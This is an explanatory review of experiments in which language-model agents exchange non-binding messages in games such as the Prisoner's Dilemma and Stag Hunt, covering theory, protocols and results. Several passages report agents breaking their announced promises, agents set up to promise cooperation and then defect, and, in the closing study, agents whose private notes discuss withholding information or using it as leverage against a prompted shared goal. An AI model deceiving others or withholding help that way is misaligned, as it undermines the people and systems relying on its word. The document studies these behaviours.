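# Effects of Cheap-Talk Messaging on Cooperation in Language-Model Game Experiments

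## What is cheap talk, and how is it tested with language models?

Cheap talk is the economists' term for messages that bind nobody and whose sending doesn't change the payoffs of a game. Researchers now study it by having large language models, the programs behind chatbots, play simple games against each other. In one such game, two copies of a model each receive a short text explaining the rules. Each agent will choose A or B without seeing the other's choice. If both choose A, each scores 3 points. If both choose B, each scores 1. If they differ, the one that chose B scores 5 and the other scores 0. Before choosing, each agent writes the other a one-sentence message, such as "We both do better if we work together." The software running the game delivers the messages only after both are written. The agents then choose, the software adds up the points, and the next round begins. An agent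 that proposed working together can still choose B, and it scores 5 if the other chooses A.

Lorè, Zhu and Heydari (2026), in *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents*, ran thousands of games in this way. Decades earlier, Farrell (1987), in *Cheap Talk, Coordination, and Entry*, described cheap talk as "costless, nonbinding, nonverifiable communication", where nonverifiable means that no outside party, such as a court, can check the message and enforce it. Such messages can still matter because, as Farrell and Rabin (1996) point out in *Cheap Talk*, listeners respond to what they hear, and their responses affect the payoffs.

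*A Survey of Experiments on Communication via Cheap Talk* (Crawford, 1998) distinguishes between using cheap talk to reveal private information and using it to signal intentions. Most of the language-model experiments concern intentions. Every agent knows the rules and the payoffs, and is uncertain only about how the others will act. An announcement is a message in which the sender says which action it will take. The sentence about working together in the round above is not an announcement, because it doesn't name an action.

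### The games

Players cooperate when they choose the action that is best for the group if everyone chooses it, and defect when they choose the action that serves themselves at the group's expense. In a social dilemma, each player gains by defecting, although all do better if all cooperate. In a coordination game, cooperating is each player's best choice if the others cooperate too.

The round above is a Prisoner's Dilemma, the standard two-player social dilemma, where A is cooperation and B is defection. Defecting earns 5 points instead of 3 against a cooperator and 1 instead of 0 against a defector, so it earns more whatever the other player does. Even a perfectly reliable promise from the other player doesn't change that. Yet two defectors get only 1 point each, while two cooperators would get 3 each.

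The Stag Hunt is a coordination game named after a story about hunters who can catch a stag only together, while each can catch a hare alone. Lorè and colleagues use the same four payoffs in a different order: 5 each if both hunt the stag, 1 each if both hunt hares, and, if they split, 3 for the hare hunter and 0 for the stag hunter. An agent now earns more by joining a partner who hunts the stag (5) than by deserting (3), but it may still hunt hares if it doubts that its partner will hunt the stag. If the partner hunts the stag with probability *p*, hunting the stag earns 5*p* on average and hunting hares earns 3*p* + (1 − *p*), so hunting the stag is the better choice only when *p* exceeds one third.

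Madmoun and Lahlou (2025), in *Communication Enables Cooperation in LLM Agents*, use a harsher, four-player version of the stag hunt. Each player scores 10 if all four hunt the stag, but if anyone does not, those who hunted it score 0. Hunting a hare scores 3 no matter what the others do. Hunting the stag therefore has the higher expected score only if the chance that all three others join in is above 30%. If they decide independently, each must be about 67% likely to do so. An agent that hunts a hare is playing safe and exploits nobody, but its choice counts as a failure to cooperate in the experiments.

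A public goods game is a social dilemma for a group, with a sliding scale in place of two actions. In Madmoun and Lahlou's version each of four players receives 20 tokens and contributes some number *c* of them to a common pot. The experimenters multiply the pot by 1.6 and divide it equally, so a player's payoff is

(20 − *c*) + 0.4 × (sum of all four contributions).

Each token a player contributes returns 0.4 tokens to every player, including the contributor, so the group gains 0.6 tokens overall while the contributor loses 0.6. If all four players contribute their 20 tokens, each ends with 32, compared with 20 if nobody contributes. If one player keeps all 20 while the other three contribute everything, that player ends with 44 and the others with 24 each.

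Several other games recur in this literature. In the table below, Snowdrift and Harmony use Lorè and colleagues' payoffs. The other games come from *When Agents Lie* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), which places five agents in each group.

| Game | Choice | Payoff to one player | Incentive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Snowdrift | A or B | 3 each for A/A; 5 for B against A, 1 for A against B; 0 each for B/B | Do the opposite of the other player |
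| Harmony | A or B | 5 each for A/A; 3 for A against B, 1 for B against A; 0 each for B/B | A is best in any case |
| Diner's Dilemma | Cheap or expensive dish, bill split equally | 3 each if all order cheap, 2 each if all order expensive, 6.80 for a lone expensive order | Social dilemma |
| Weakest Link | Effort from 0 to 5 | 3 × the lowest effort in the group − 2 × own effort | Coordination game |
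| Volunteer's Dilemma | Volunteer or not | 0 for volunteering; otherwise 1 if someone else volunteers, −5 if nobody does | Volunteer only if nobody else will |
| El Farol Bar | Go or stay home | 10 for going if fewer than half go, −5 if half or more do; 0 at home | Do what the majority does not |
| Fishing commons | Catch 0 to 5 fish | Own catch, or 0 for everyone if the group takes more than 3 fish per player | Share out a limited total |

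In commons games, agents share a resource that overuse destroys. The fishing game in the table is a borderline social dilemma because five agents taking three fish each reach the limit exactly, and if any agent takes a fourth, that agent also ends up with nothing. In negotiations, by contrast, no single action counts as cooperating. In *Knowing Whom to Trust is not Enough* (2026), each party has private scores for the possible deals and a minimum it will accept. *Talk is Cheap, Communication is Hard* (2026) gives two parties up to five exchanges of free text per round, separate from the purchase that closes the deal.

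### How a language model becomes a player

To have a language model play a game, researchers write a program that sends it text prompts, reads its replies and keeps score. The system prompt, a standing instruction at the start of the conversation, contains the rules. Lorè and colleagues describe the payoffs there in English sentences, leave out the game's usual name and tell the model to get as many points as possible. They also vary the story, so that the same game takes place between two chief executives, two friends or two nations.

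A language model retains no information between calls, so the prompt has to include anything about earlier rounds that the model is meant to use. Experiments differ in what they include. Madmoun and Lahlou put the full record of past messages and actions in every prompt. Shi and colleagues have each agent rate every other player's trustworthiness from 1 to 5 after each round and add a sentence or two of comment. They copy these notes into the agent's next planning prompt, so its record of being cheated is partly its own summary of the event.

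A language model can reply differently to the same prompt because the software picks each token (a word or piece of a word) at random, using probabilities the model assigns. When a setting called temperature is zero, the software always picks the most likely token, and higher values make it more likely to pick others. Madmoun and Lahlou set the temperature to 0.7, and Lorè and colleagues set it to 0.8. Because replies vary, a single game is weak evidence of how a model tends to play, so researchers repeat each game many times. Lorè and colleagues play 100 ten-round games for every combination of model, game, story and message condition, 19,200 games in all.

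Finally, the program has to extract a move from the reply. Madmoun and Lahlou ask for a structured answer with one field for step-by-step reasoning and another for the choice. Lorè and colleagues ask for a single letter. If the reply contains more, their program takes the first standalone A or B. If it finds neither, it enters B and records an error. B means defection in the Prisoner's Dilemma, so an unreadable reply would be counted as defection. Their main analysis drops every game with such an error.

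The set-up resembles a laboratory experiment with people, but two differences affect how to interpret the results. First, experimenters pay people according to their score, which Crawford describes as the means of controlling what they want. A language model is only told to maximize points, and it is uncertain how much that instruction governs its choices. Second, human experiments usually reshuffle partners after each game to keep reputations from forming, while language-model experiments with several rounds mostly keep the same agents together. A broken promise can therefore lower the sender's later score by changing how the partner plays, even though sending the message has no direct effect on the score.

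### Where the protocols differ

Experiments labeled "cheap talk" can differ widely in what they let agents say. Madmoun and Lahlou allow one word. Lorè and colleagues allow one short sentence, which can express goodwill or give a warning, but their prompt forbids the agent to disclose its choice of action. Shi and colleagues require agents to announce an action to the group along with a free-text message.

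The order in which agents write also matters. When they write simultaneously, no agent can adapt its message to the others. Messages count as simultaneous here if no agent sees another's message before writing its own, even if the software calls the models one after another, as it does in the opening example. Shi and colleagues have their five agents announce in turn, so the last agent has read four announcements before making its own.

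Some experiments repeat the game, with a message stage before every round, and others play it only once. In a single game, an agent has no record of its partner's behavior and no later rounds to consider. In repeated games, it matters whether agents know which round is the last, because nobody can retaliate after it. Lorè and colleagues play ten rounds but tell the agents only that the number is undetermined. Madmoun and Lahlou's rules for the Stag Hunt give three rounds, but their prompt for the version without messages gives ten.

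The experiments on promises differ most in who writes the promise. In *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) use assigned announcements, which the experimenter writes and attributes to the model. The prompt states what "you" publicly announced and how many of the other agents announced each action, then asks for the actual choice. Only one model takes part in each scenario, and the other players exist only in the prompt. This lets the researchers test every possible combination of announcements and put each model in exactly the same situations, but the model never made the promise it is keeping or breaking. In *When Agents Lie*, the same group switched to self-chosen announcements, which each agent writes itself.

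That second experiment also adds a private plan. Before announcing anything, each agent writes down what it intends to do and what it will tell the others, and the software shows it this plan again at the later stages. A broken announcement counts as a planned deviation if the plan already contained it, as when an agent planned to order the expensive dish, announced the cheap one and ordered the expensive one. In games where agents choose a number, the formula for this measure is slightly looser than its description. Shi and colleagues write that the final action must match the plan, but their formula requires only that the announcement differ from both the plan and the action. An agent that planned to contribute 0 tokens, announced 5 and gave 2 would meet the formula's condition without fitting the description. The plan is also generated text, and it may not reflect the process that produces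 the action.

Finally, experimenters choose which models play together. Copies of one model may share habits of speech and reasoning that make agreement easy. Madmoun and Lahlou compare groups of four different models with groups made up of two pairs from the same family. Shi and colleagues place one or two agents running one model among a majority running another, and vary the minority's place in the speaking order.

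### What researchers measure

The individual cooperation rate is the share of all decisions that are cooperative (in a public goods game, the share of tokens that players contribute). The group cooperation rate is the share of rounds in which every member cooperates. The payoff is the average score per agent per round. The promise-breaking rate is the share of decisions in which an agent's action differs from what it announced, regardless of who benefits. The switching rate is the share of rounds after the first in which an agent changes its action from the previous round.

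These measures can easily give conflicting results. The table below shows four invented groups, each playing four rounds of the four-player Stag Hunt with payoffs of 10, 3 and 0.

| What the group does | What everyone announces | Individual cooperation | Group cooperation | Average payoff | Promise-breaking | Switching |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three always hunt the stag, the fourth always a hare | Stag | 75% | 0% | 0.75 | 25% | 0% |
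| All hunt the stag in rounds 1 and 3, all hunt hares in 2 and 4 | Stag | 50% | 50% | 6.50 | 50% | 100% |
| All always hunt hares | Hare | 0% | 0% | 3.00 | 0% | 0% |
| All always hunt the stag | Hare | 100% | 100% | 10.00 | 100% | 0% |

The group with three faithful stag hunters has a high individual cooperation rate but the lowest payoff of the four groups, lower even than the group in which nobody cooperates. The group that always hunts hares is perfectly honest, while the group with the best payoff breaks every promise. The promise-breaking rate alone therefore doesn't show whether players are exploiting one another or cooperating.

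Switching rates can distinguish populations with the same average cooperation rate. A cooperation rate of 50% could come from a population in which half the agents always cooperate, or from one in which every agent alternates. An agent that picks A with a fixed probability *p*, regardless of earlier rounds, changes its action between rounds with probability 2*p*(1 − *p*), which is never more than one half. As Lorè and colleagues note, a switching rate well above 50% therefore indicates systematic alternation rather than randomness. A low switching rate may mean steady cooperation or steady defection.

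Whether cooperation rises when agents can send messages and whether agents do what they said they would are separate questions. Answering the first requires comparing the same game with and without a message stage. *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* cannot provide that comparison because every scenario in it begins with an assigned announcement. The messages in Lorè and colleagues' games are of little help with the second question because the prompt tells agents not to disclose their actions.

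Adding a message stage can change play for reasons other than what the messages say, because it gives the model more text to read and may also bring additional reasoning or different instructions. The message content effect is the part of the change that comes from what the message says. To isolate it, an experimenter can replace the partner's message with a dummy message of irrelevant text. Lorè and colleagues use four short sentences, including statements that grass is green and that seven is odd. If agents behaved the same way after reading the dummy message as after reading a real one, the partner's words would be unlikely to be the cause of the change.

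## What can a free, non-binding message change in theory?

A cheap-talk message does not change the payoffs, so in standard game theory it can affect play only by changing what players expect each other to do. It can affect the listener's play only if the listener has a reason to believe it and the listener's best action depends on what they expect the other player to do.

### When a message is worth believing

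If a listener ignores everything the sender says, the sender loses nothing by talking at random, and if the sender talks at random, the listener is right to ignore it. Neither gains by changing strategy alone, so this is an equilibrium, called a babbling equilibrium. Farrell and Rabin note that one always exists, so theory never guarantees that adding a message stage will have an effect. But they find babbling absurd when the players share a language and honest talk would help both. People start from the literal meaning of a statement and then ask why the speaker would want them to believe it. Language models learn from human text and presumably start from literal meaning too, but that is an assumption added to the theory.

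Farrell and Rabin give two tests for an announcement. It is self-committing if the sender would want to carry it out once the listener believed it. It is self-signaling if the sender wants the listener to believe it only when it is true. Suppose Susan and Roberto want to eat together and don't care which of three restaurants they choose. Susan's announcement that she is going to the second one passes both tests. If Roberto believes her, he will go there, so she will want to go there too. If she were going elsewhere, she would not want him to believe the announcement.

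In *Co-ordination, Spillovers, and Cheap Talk*, Baliga and Morris (2002) write the tests as inequalities. Let *g*(*a*, *b*) be the sender's payoff when the sender plays *a* and the listener plays *b*, and let *b*\*(*a*) be the listener's best reply to *a*.

- Action *a* is self-committing if *g*(*a*, *b*\*(*a*)) > *g*(*a*′, *b*\*(*a*)) for every other action *a*′.
- The game is self-signaling if *g*(*a*, *b*\*(*a*)) > *g*(*a*, *b*) for every action *a* and every reply *b* other than the best one.

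A self-committing action and the best reply to it form a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no player gains by switching alone. A promise to cooperate in a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma is not self-committing, because the sender prefers to defect whatever the listener believes. The promise also gives the listener no evidence of the sender's plan, because the sender wants the listener to cooperate either way.

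Messages about private information raise a similar credibility problem. In Crawford and Sobel's 1982 model, a sender knows something the listener needs to make a decision, and the two want similar but not identical decisions. Farrell and Rabin give the example of a job candidate who wants to seem somewhat abler than she is, but not so able that she gets a job she can't handle. Precise claims about her ability aren't credible because she would exaggerate every number. Broad categories can work because she could exaggerate only by claiming the next category up, which may overstate her ability more than she wants. Crawford explains that the categories can become finer as the two sides' interests get closer, and that when their interests are directly opposed, messages carry no information (babbling).

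### Aumann's objection

In the Stag Hunt, a promise to hunt the stag is self-committing, because if the partner believes it, the hunter does best by keeping it. The game theorist Robert Aumann argued in 1990 that this doesn't make the promise informative. In his version, two stag hunters get 9 each and two rabbit hunters get 7 each. If they choose differently, the rabbit hunter gets 8 and the stag hunter gets 0. A player who has decided to hunt rabbits still wants the other to hunt the stag, because that raises their own score from 7 to 8. Players therefore have a motive to promise the stag whichever animal they plan to hunt, so the listener can't infer the speaker's plan from the promise.

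In *When Are Nash Equilibria Self-Enforcing?*, Clark, Kay and Sefton (1997) point out that the argument doesn't apply if the safe action's payoff is the same whatever the other player does. The two Stag Hunts that researchers have given to language models differ in this respect.

| Version | Chance that each other player hunts the stag must exceed | Hare hunter's gain if the others hunt the stag | Sender's loss from deserting those who believed the promise |
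|---|---|---|---|
| Madmoun and Lahlou, four players | 67% | 0 | 7 |
| Lorè and colleagues, two players | 33% | 2 | 2 |
| Aumann, two players | 87.5% | 1 | 1 |

In Madmoun and Lahlou's game, a player who hunts hare gains nothing by persuading the others to hunt stag, so a promise to hunt stag should be easy to believe. Lorè and colleagues' game is open to Aumann's objection that even a player who plans to hunt hare benefits from making that promise, although its players need much less confidence that others will hunt stag before doing so themselves.

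*Self-Serving Cheap Talk* (Charness, 2000) quotes Farrell's reply that Aumann's objection is compelling if a player chooses an action before a message, but much less clear if the message comes first. A sender who has not yet chosen an action and expects the listener to believe the promise earns more by keeping it (9 points) than by breaking it (8 points). In most language-model protocols, the message comes first. Shi and colleagues' protocol is an exception because the model makes a private plan before its announcement. Charness also notes that if sending a false signal leaves the sender even slightly worse off, one model predicts the efficient outcome.

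Ellingsen and Östling, in *When Does Communication Improve Coordination?*, reply by dropping the assumption that players are perfectly rational and expect the same of others. The simplest players in their model act at random and, having no reason to lie, say truthfully what they will do. One-step players believe announcements and respond to them. A two-step sender expects a one-step listener, and so promises to hunt the stag and does. If both players reason at least two steps, communication leads them both to hunt the stag. A one-step sender, however, expects a partner who acts at random. Against such a partner, hunting rabbits earns 7.5 on average and hunting the stag earns 4.5, so the sender honestly announces rabbits.

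Aumann's objection is strongest when the listener is unsure what type of player is speaking. In Baliga and Morris's example, two firms decide whether to invest. Investing costs 90 and returns 100, but only if both invest. With probability one fifth, the first firm's cost is 110, in which case it never invests. Even if the first firm always invests when its cost is low, the second firm loses 10 on average by investing (0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 90), so without talk neither invests. If the first firm can announce its cost, the outcome depends on how each firm is affected by the other's investment. If each loses 1 when the other invests, a high-cost firm has no reason to mislead and admits its cost, so a low-cost firm is believable and both invest. If each instead gains 1 when the other invests, a high-cost firm will claim to be low-cost, so the claim is not credible and neither firm invests in any equilibrium.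 An agent paired with an unfamiliar model is similar to the second firm in that it doesn't know whether its partner would ever cooperate.

### What a change in beliefs can do

In the four-player Stag Hunt, messages can raise an agent's confidence that all three others will join in above 30%, the level at which hunting the stag becomes worthwhile. Suppose that without messages the agent thinks each of the others has an independent 50% chance of joining. The probability that all three join is then 0.125, so hunting the stag earns 1.25 points on average, and the agent takes the certain 3 points for a hare. If all three announce that they will hunt the stag and the agent thinks each announcement is 90% reliable, the probability rises to 0.73 and the average to 7.3 points. At 60% reliability the average is only 2.2 points, and the agent should still hunt a hare. A modest difference in trust can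 therefore switch a whole group from no cooperation to full cooperation. If the others' choices are positively correlated, as they might be for copies of one model, the agent needs less confidence in each of them.

Cooperation in the Weakest Link game requires more trust. An agent gives up 2 points for each additional unit of effort and gets 3 back only if the other four agents match it, so the extra effort is worthwhile on average only if the chance that all four match it exceeds two thirds. If they decide independently, each must be about 90% likely to do so.

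In the one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma no amount of trust is enough. If the partner cooperates with probability *q*, then

- cooperating earns 3*q* on average;
- defecting earns 5*q* + (1 − *q*) = 1 + 4*q*.

Defecting has an expected payoff 1 + *q* higher than cooperating, which is a positive gap for every *q*. The gap widens as *q* rises, so a more convincing promise from the partner increases the advantage of defecting.

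The conclusion changes if players dislike breaking their word. Suppose a player who defects after promising to cooperate feels this as a loss of *k* points. Cooperating is then at least as good as defecting if 3*q* ≥ 1 + 4*q* − *k*, which simplifies to *k* ≥ 1 + *q*. A player who is sure that the partner will defect needs *k* to be at least 1 to keep the promise, and one who is sure that the partner will cooperate needs it to be at least 2. With *k* = 1.5, each player would keep its word only if it thought the partner at least as likely to defect as to cooperate, so the game has in effect become Snowdrift.

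A player might also mind breaking a promise only to someone who keeps theirs. If *q* is the probability that the partner cooperates and *k* is how much the player minds, cooperating is at least as good as defecting when *q* × (*k* − 1) ≥ 1. With *k* = 3, the partner must be at least 50% likely to cooperate. The game is then a Stag Hunt, in which reassurance matters again. Farrell and Rabin remark that people playing a Prisoner's Dilemma for moderate stakes behave as if it were a coordination game of this kind.

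Standard theory sets *k*, the penalty for lying, to zero. A language model loses no points by lying unless the experimenter deducts them, so *k* would have to stand for whatever tendency its training gave it to act in line with what it has written. In the public goods game, the *k* needed to sustain a promise doesn't depend on beliefs about the other players, because withholding a token gains 0.6 whatever they do. A player who promised all 20 tokens therefore needs a *k* of at least 12 to keep the promise rather than contribute nothing.

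### What repetition adds

When the same players meet again, a promise can be worth keeping even with *k* = 0. Let *T* be the payoff for defecting against a cooperator (5), *R* the payoff for mutual cooperation (3) and *P* the payoff for mutual defection (1), and let *δ* be the probability that another round follows the current one. Suppose both players use the grim trigger strategy: cooperate until someone defects, then defect forever. Continued cooperation earns *R*/(1 − *δ*) on average. Defecting now earns *T* once and *P* in every later round, or *T* + *δP*/(1 − *δ*). Cooperation is at least as good if

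*δ* ≥ (*T* − *R*)/(*T* − *P*) = (5 − 3)/(5 − 1) = 0.5.

This argument fails if everyone knows which round is the last. Both players will defect in that round, so cooperating in the round before earns no reward, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round.

Permanent defection is an equilibrium too, for every value of *δ*, and when *δ* is high there are many others, including some where the players take turns exploiting each other. Talk can help players settle on one equilibrium. The proposal "let's cooperate until one of us defects" is self-committing when *δ* is high enough. It is not self-signaling, because a player who plans to defect from the start also wants the partner to accept it, which would earn the defector 5 instead of 1 in the first round. Farrell and Rabin make this point about rival firms that propose to restrict output together, but they don't conclude that such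 talk is harmless, and they note that antitrust law doesn't treat it as harmless either.

Talk also lets players resume cooperation after a lapse. Under the grim trigger, a single defection, even an accidental one, leaves both players with 1 point per round, and both would gain by agreeing to return to 3. But if an apology restores cooperation immediately, defection goes unpunished, since the defector gets 5 and then 3 in every later round. One round of mutual defection before cooperation resumes is still too little punishment, because the defector gains 2 now and loses only 2*δ*. Two rounds are enough if *δ* + *δ*² ≥ 1, which holds when *δ* is above about 0.62. Messages that repair cooperation can therefore weaken it if agents come to expect quick forgiveness.

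### Evolutionary models

In evolutionary models, strategies spread because players copy those who score well rather than reason about payoffs. For two-player coordination games, Banerjee and Weibull (2000) found that as the number of available messages grows, the evolutionarily stable payoffs cluster only around the efficient one.

Social dilemmas are harder. *Network reciprocity turns cheap talk into a force for cooperation* (Song, Shen and Han, 2025) simulates anonymous one-shot encounters in which each player can send a free signal of intent to cooperate, then either gives up some payoff to benefit the other or doesn't. Some players always signal and cooperate, and some do neither. Conditional cooperators signal and cooperate only with others who signal, while strategic defectors signal and then defect. The last two types also lose a little payoff for reasoning. When anyone can meet anyone,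 cooperation dies out unless payoffs hardly affect whose strategies players copy. On a square grid, where players meet and copy only their four neighbors, cooperation can survive in clusters.

*Complete strategy spaces reveal hidden pathways to cooperation* (Song, Ogbo and colleagues, 2026) adds the four remaining combinations of signal and response. With mutual cooperation worth 1 point, high cooperation on the grid now persists until the cost of cooperating reaches about 0.3, as long as the reasoning cost stays below about 0.25. With the original four strategies, the limit was about 0.15. One of the new strategies stays silent and cooperates only with other silent players. In mild dilemmas, it is part of a cycle. Unconditional defectors displace these silent players, and conditional cooperators displace the defectors. Unconditional cooperators then displace the conditional ones because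 they save the reasoning cost, and the silent players exploit the unconditional cooperators. In *Exploration enhances cooperation in the multi-agent communication system* (Song, Shen and colleagues, 2026), players also occasionally try a random strategy, and cooperation on networks peaks when they do so in about one update per thousand.

These results carry over poorly to a pair of language models. The agents in the games described so far don't copy successful neighbors, and the simulated signals are always received correctly. The simulated dilemmas are also milder. In the 5, 3, 1, 0 Prisoner's Dilemma, mutual cooperation gives each player 2 points more than mutual defection, and defecting gains a player 2 points against a cooperator and 1 against a defector. Dividing by the 2-point benefit of mutual cooperation, as in the simulations, makes the gains from defecting 1 and 0.5, both well above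 0.3.

### Predictions for each type of game

In Snowdrift, players need to settle who plays A and who plays B. If they can't tell their roles apart, the equilibrium without talk has each playing A one third of the time, for an average of 1.67 points. If talk leads them to an A/B split, the cooperation rate rises to 50% and the average payoff to 3. However, each player would rather be the one playing B, and if both announce B at the same time, the roles remain unsettled. Speaking in turn avoids this but favors whoever speaks first. In the Volunteer's Dilemma, for example, an agent that has heard and believed four refusals does best to volunteer, because it then gets 0 points instead of −5.

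| Type of game | Predicted effect of messages if *k* = 0 | Is a believed announcement worth keeping? |
|---|---|---|
| Stag Hunt, Weakest Link | A large rise in cooperation once trust passes the threshold | Yes |
| Harmony | None, because A is best anyway | Yes, if it is A |
| Snowdrift, Volunteer's Dilemma, El Farol Bar | Fewer clashes, with no general rise in cooperation | Yes, if the announcements fit together |
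| Social dilemma, played once | None | Not if it promises cooperation |
| Social dilemma, repeated with no known end | A possible rise if *δ* is high enough | Yes, while future cooperation is worth more than defecting now |
| Negotiation with private information | Vague but useful disclosure where interests overlap | Not applicable, because the claims are about facts |

*When Numbers Start Talking* (2026), an experiment with language models, reports that messages had a weaker effect in the Prisoner's Dilemma than in the Stag Hunt, as expected. If messages do raise cooperation in a one-shot social dilemma, greater trust in the partner can't explain why an agent that cares only about its own score would cooperate. Either the agent puts some weight on keeping its word or on the other player's score, or it has misjudged the game, or something other than the content of the messages has changed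 its choice.

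## Do messages help when cooperation is in every agent's interest?

In a Stag Hunt, an agent does best to cooperate if it is confident enough that the others will too, so a message only has to give it that confidence. Madmoun and Lahlou tested this by running their four-player version with and without a message stage.

### One word in a four-player Stag Hunt

The players were Mixtral-8x22B, Qwen2.5-72B, Llama-3.3-70B and DeepSeek-V3, four models from 2024 with downloadable weights. Mixed groups had one agent of each model, and paired groups had two pairs, each from a single model family. Each game lasted three rounds. In the version with messages, every agent broadcast one word at the start of each round and saw all four words before choosing.

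With messages, cooperation rose from 0% to 96.7% in mixed groups and from 52.2% to 100% in paired groups. One version of the paper gives 48.3% and 50.0% for the conditions with messages, half the figures above. The 50.0% can't be right, because agents in paired groups averaged 30.0 points with a spread of zero, and three rounds can yield 30 points only if all four agents hunt the stag every time. For mixed groups, *Byzantine Cheap Talk* (El Mir, Takáč and Lahlou, 2026) cites the higher figure, and Lahlou is an author of both papers. The halving may have come from counting each broadcast word as a second decision.

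Without messages, agents in paired groups averaged 17.9 points, with a spread of 11.8. If the 52.2% refers to individual decisions, this average implies that all four agents hunted the stag in about 45% of rounds. If rounds had succeeded independently at that rate, the standard deviation of the three-round total would be only about 6.5. The wider spread suggests that groups tended to succeed in every round or fail in every round. Messages therefore seem to have helped mostly in groups that would otherwise have failed in every round.

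Agents mostly used their one word to name the action. "Stag" made up 73% of the messages in cooperative rounds, and Madmoun and Lahlou report that "together", "cooperate" and "hunt" worked less well because they don't refer directly to the choice. "Hunt" fits both options, since the other is to hunt a hare. But the other 27% of messages used different words, so at least 27% of cooperative rounds included a word other than "stag". A clear announcement probably helps, but agents could cooperate without all four saying "stag".

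The result fits the theory, which predicts that the message "stag" is easy to believe in this game and that a moderate increase in trust can move a whole group from hunting hares to hunting the stag. The size of the effect is less certain. Madmoun and Lahlou call this a pilot study and don't state how many games they ran, and their two prompts differ in more than the message.

### A later baseline

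El Mir and colleagues used the same payoffs, four models and one-word broadcast. They mainly studied agents programmed to promise to hunt the stag but hunt hares instead, but they also ran 20 games without any such agent. In those games, all four agents hunted the stag in 77% of rounds (±13 percentage points), and the average payoff was 8.0 points per round out of a possible 10.

This looks much weaker than 96.7%, but the two figures may measure different things. In the same 20 games, 89% of individual decisions were to hunt the stag. If Madmoun and Lahlou's 96.7% is a share of individual decisions, all four agents could have cooperated in anywhere from about 87% to 97% of rounds, depending on how the defections were distributed.

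The games also differed in length. El Mir and colleagues ran five rounds, and individual cooperation fell from 98% in the first to 85% in the last. It averaged about 92% over the first three rounds, which is closer to the earlier result. They also set the temperature to 0 instead of 0.7 and gave each model the same seat in every game, so their 20 games are close to repetitions of a single game. Their results support the finding that groups with messages usually cooperate, but they don't retest the 0% baseline because every game included messages.

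Results from the other groups suggest that the outcome depends on the models. When GPT-4o replaced one of the original models, it sometimes hunted a hare in the first round, before anyone had broken a promise. It did so in 8 of 13 games in one set of groups and 4 of 14 in another, and one agent hunting a hare is enough to make the stag hunt fail. In one case, GPT-4o wrote that all the players had said "stag" in some form, but that their inconsistent capitalization might be a sign of poor coordination.

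### When agents prefer different ways of cooperating

Players in the Stag Hunt agree on which outcome is best, but players in the Battle of the Sexes don't. The second game is named after a couple who want to spend the evening together but prefer different events. In *Strategic Communication and Language Bias in Multi-Agent LLM Coordination*, Buscemi, Proverbio and colleagues (2025) gave the first player 10 points and the second 7 if both chose the first option, the reverse if both chose the second, and nothing to either if they chose differently. If each player picks its own favorite with probability 10/17, neither can gain by changing strategy alone. They then match 48% of the time and average 4.1 points each, compared with 8.5 if they always match.

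Buscemi and colleagues had GPT-4o and Llama 4 Maverick each play against a copy of itself in English, Arabic and Vietnamese, in games of one or ten rounds. They told each agent to be cooperative or selfish, and told some agents how many rounds there would be. They ran every combination ten times with messages and ten times without, about 1,400 games in all. In the games with messages, each agent sent one free-text message before every choice.

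Messages mostly did not help. GPT-4o agents playing without messages went from almost never matching in the first round to matching moderately often by the tenth. When they could send messages, their matching rate rose only slightly and stayed lower overall. Llama 4 Maverick agents improved modestly over ten rounds without messages and got slightly worse with them. Llama agents scored as well or better with messages in Vietnamese, but often slightly worse in English and Arabic, especially in single-round games. The confidence intervals are wide, so the differences between languages may be noise. Still, there is no sign of an improvement like the one in the Stag Hunt, although the agents had far more room to write. In single-round English games, GPT-4o's messages averaged almost 300 characters and Llama's more than 400.

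A likely explanation is that one message each is too little to settle a disagreement, since each agent may propose the outcome it prefers, or both may offer to give way. Agents that play several rounds without messages can at least adapt to what the other did in the previous round. Buscemi and colleagues didn't analyze what agents proposed or whether they followed through, so their data can't confirm this.

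Longer discussions can help in a different coordination problem. *DPBench* (Hasan and BusiReddyGari, 2026) uses the Dining Philosophers problem, in which five agents sit in a circle with one fork between each pair of neighbors, and each needs both adjacent forks to eat. If every agent grabs the fork on the same side, the group is deadlocked and nobody can eat. Groups of Gemini 2.5 Flash agents deadlocked in 90% of games when they acted simultaneously without talking, and in 0% when they had three rounds of discussion before acting. This comparison covers only one model, which had a lot of room for improvement, since GPT-5.2 deadlocked in only 25% of games with the default set-up. Having agents act in turn was another remedy, and it solved the problem for four of the six models.

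### When helping costs nothing

In other settings, an agent can help the group without gaining or losing anything itself. A self-interested agent is then indifferent between helping and not helping, so theory doesn't predict which it will do.

Madmoun and Lahlou's appendix contains such a case, although they present it as a check that their findings extend to stronger models. They tested GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and o1-preview in a four-player public goods game where players could also give up points to reduce each other's scores. They multiplied the pot by 4 instead of 1.6, so each contributed token returned exactly one token to the contributor. Contributing therefore did not lower a player's own payoff, which before any punishment was 20 plus whatever the other three gave. Cooperation was 0% without messages and 100% with them, and the average payoff rose from 192.1 to 480.0. The second payoff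 is puzzling, because ten rounds of full contributions should yield 800 points each before punishment, and 480 is what six rounds would yield. Messages clearly increased cooperation in this game, but this is not a second Stag Hunt result.

Yadav, Black and Sourbut (2026), in *More Capable, Less Cooperative?*, tested free help in a more demanding setting. Ten copies of one model work in an imaginary company for 20 rounds. Each starts with some of 100 pieces of information and always has two tasks that each need four pieces. A public directory shows who holds what. Agents can send any number of requests and pieces at no cost, and a sender keeps its own copy. Only the agent that submits a task earns money for it, but every agent is prompted to maximize the whole system's revenue and to cooperate. These transfers aren't pure cheap talk, because the recipient can't complete its task without them.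 The experiment therefore tests whether free communication and a shared goal are enough for agents to cooperate, not whether adding messages helps.

A simple script that asks every holder for information, answers every request and submits every finished task completes about 204 tasks. To find out why models fall short, Yadav and colleagues automated one side of the exchange at a time. In one version, software makes all the requests and the agent decides only what to send and when to submit, so a low score suggests unwillingness to share. In the other, software answers all requests and the agent decides only what to ask for and when to submit, so a low score suggests inability. They also searched the agents' private notes for language about withholding information or using it as leverage.

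| Model | Score, nothing automated | Score, requests automated | Score, replies automated | Notes with withholding language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 79% | 99% | 89% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 65% | 91% | 80% | 0% |
| o3-mini | 50% | 17% | 92% | 0.1% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 46% | 71% | 76% | 2.7% |
| GPT-5-mini | 39% | 19% | 95% | 8.1% |
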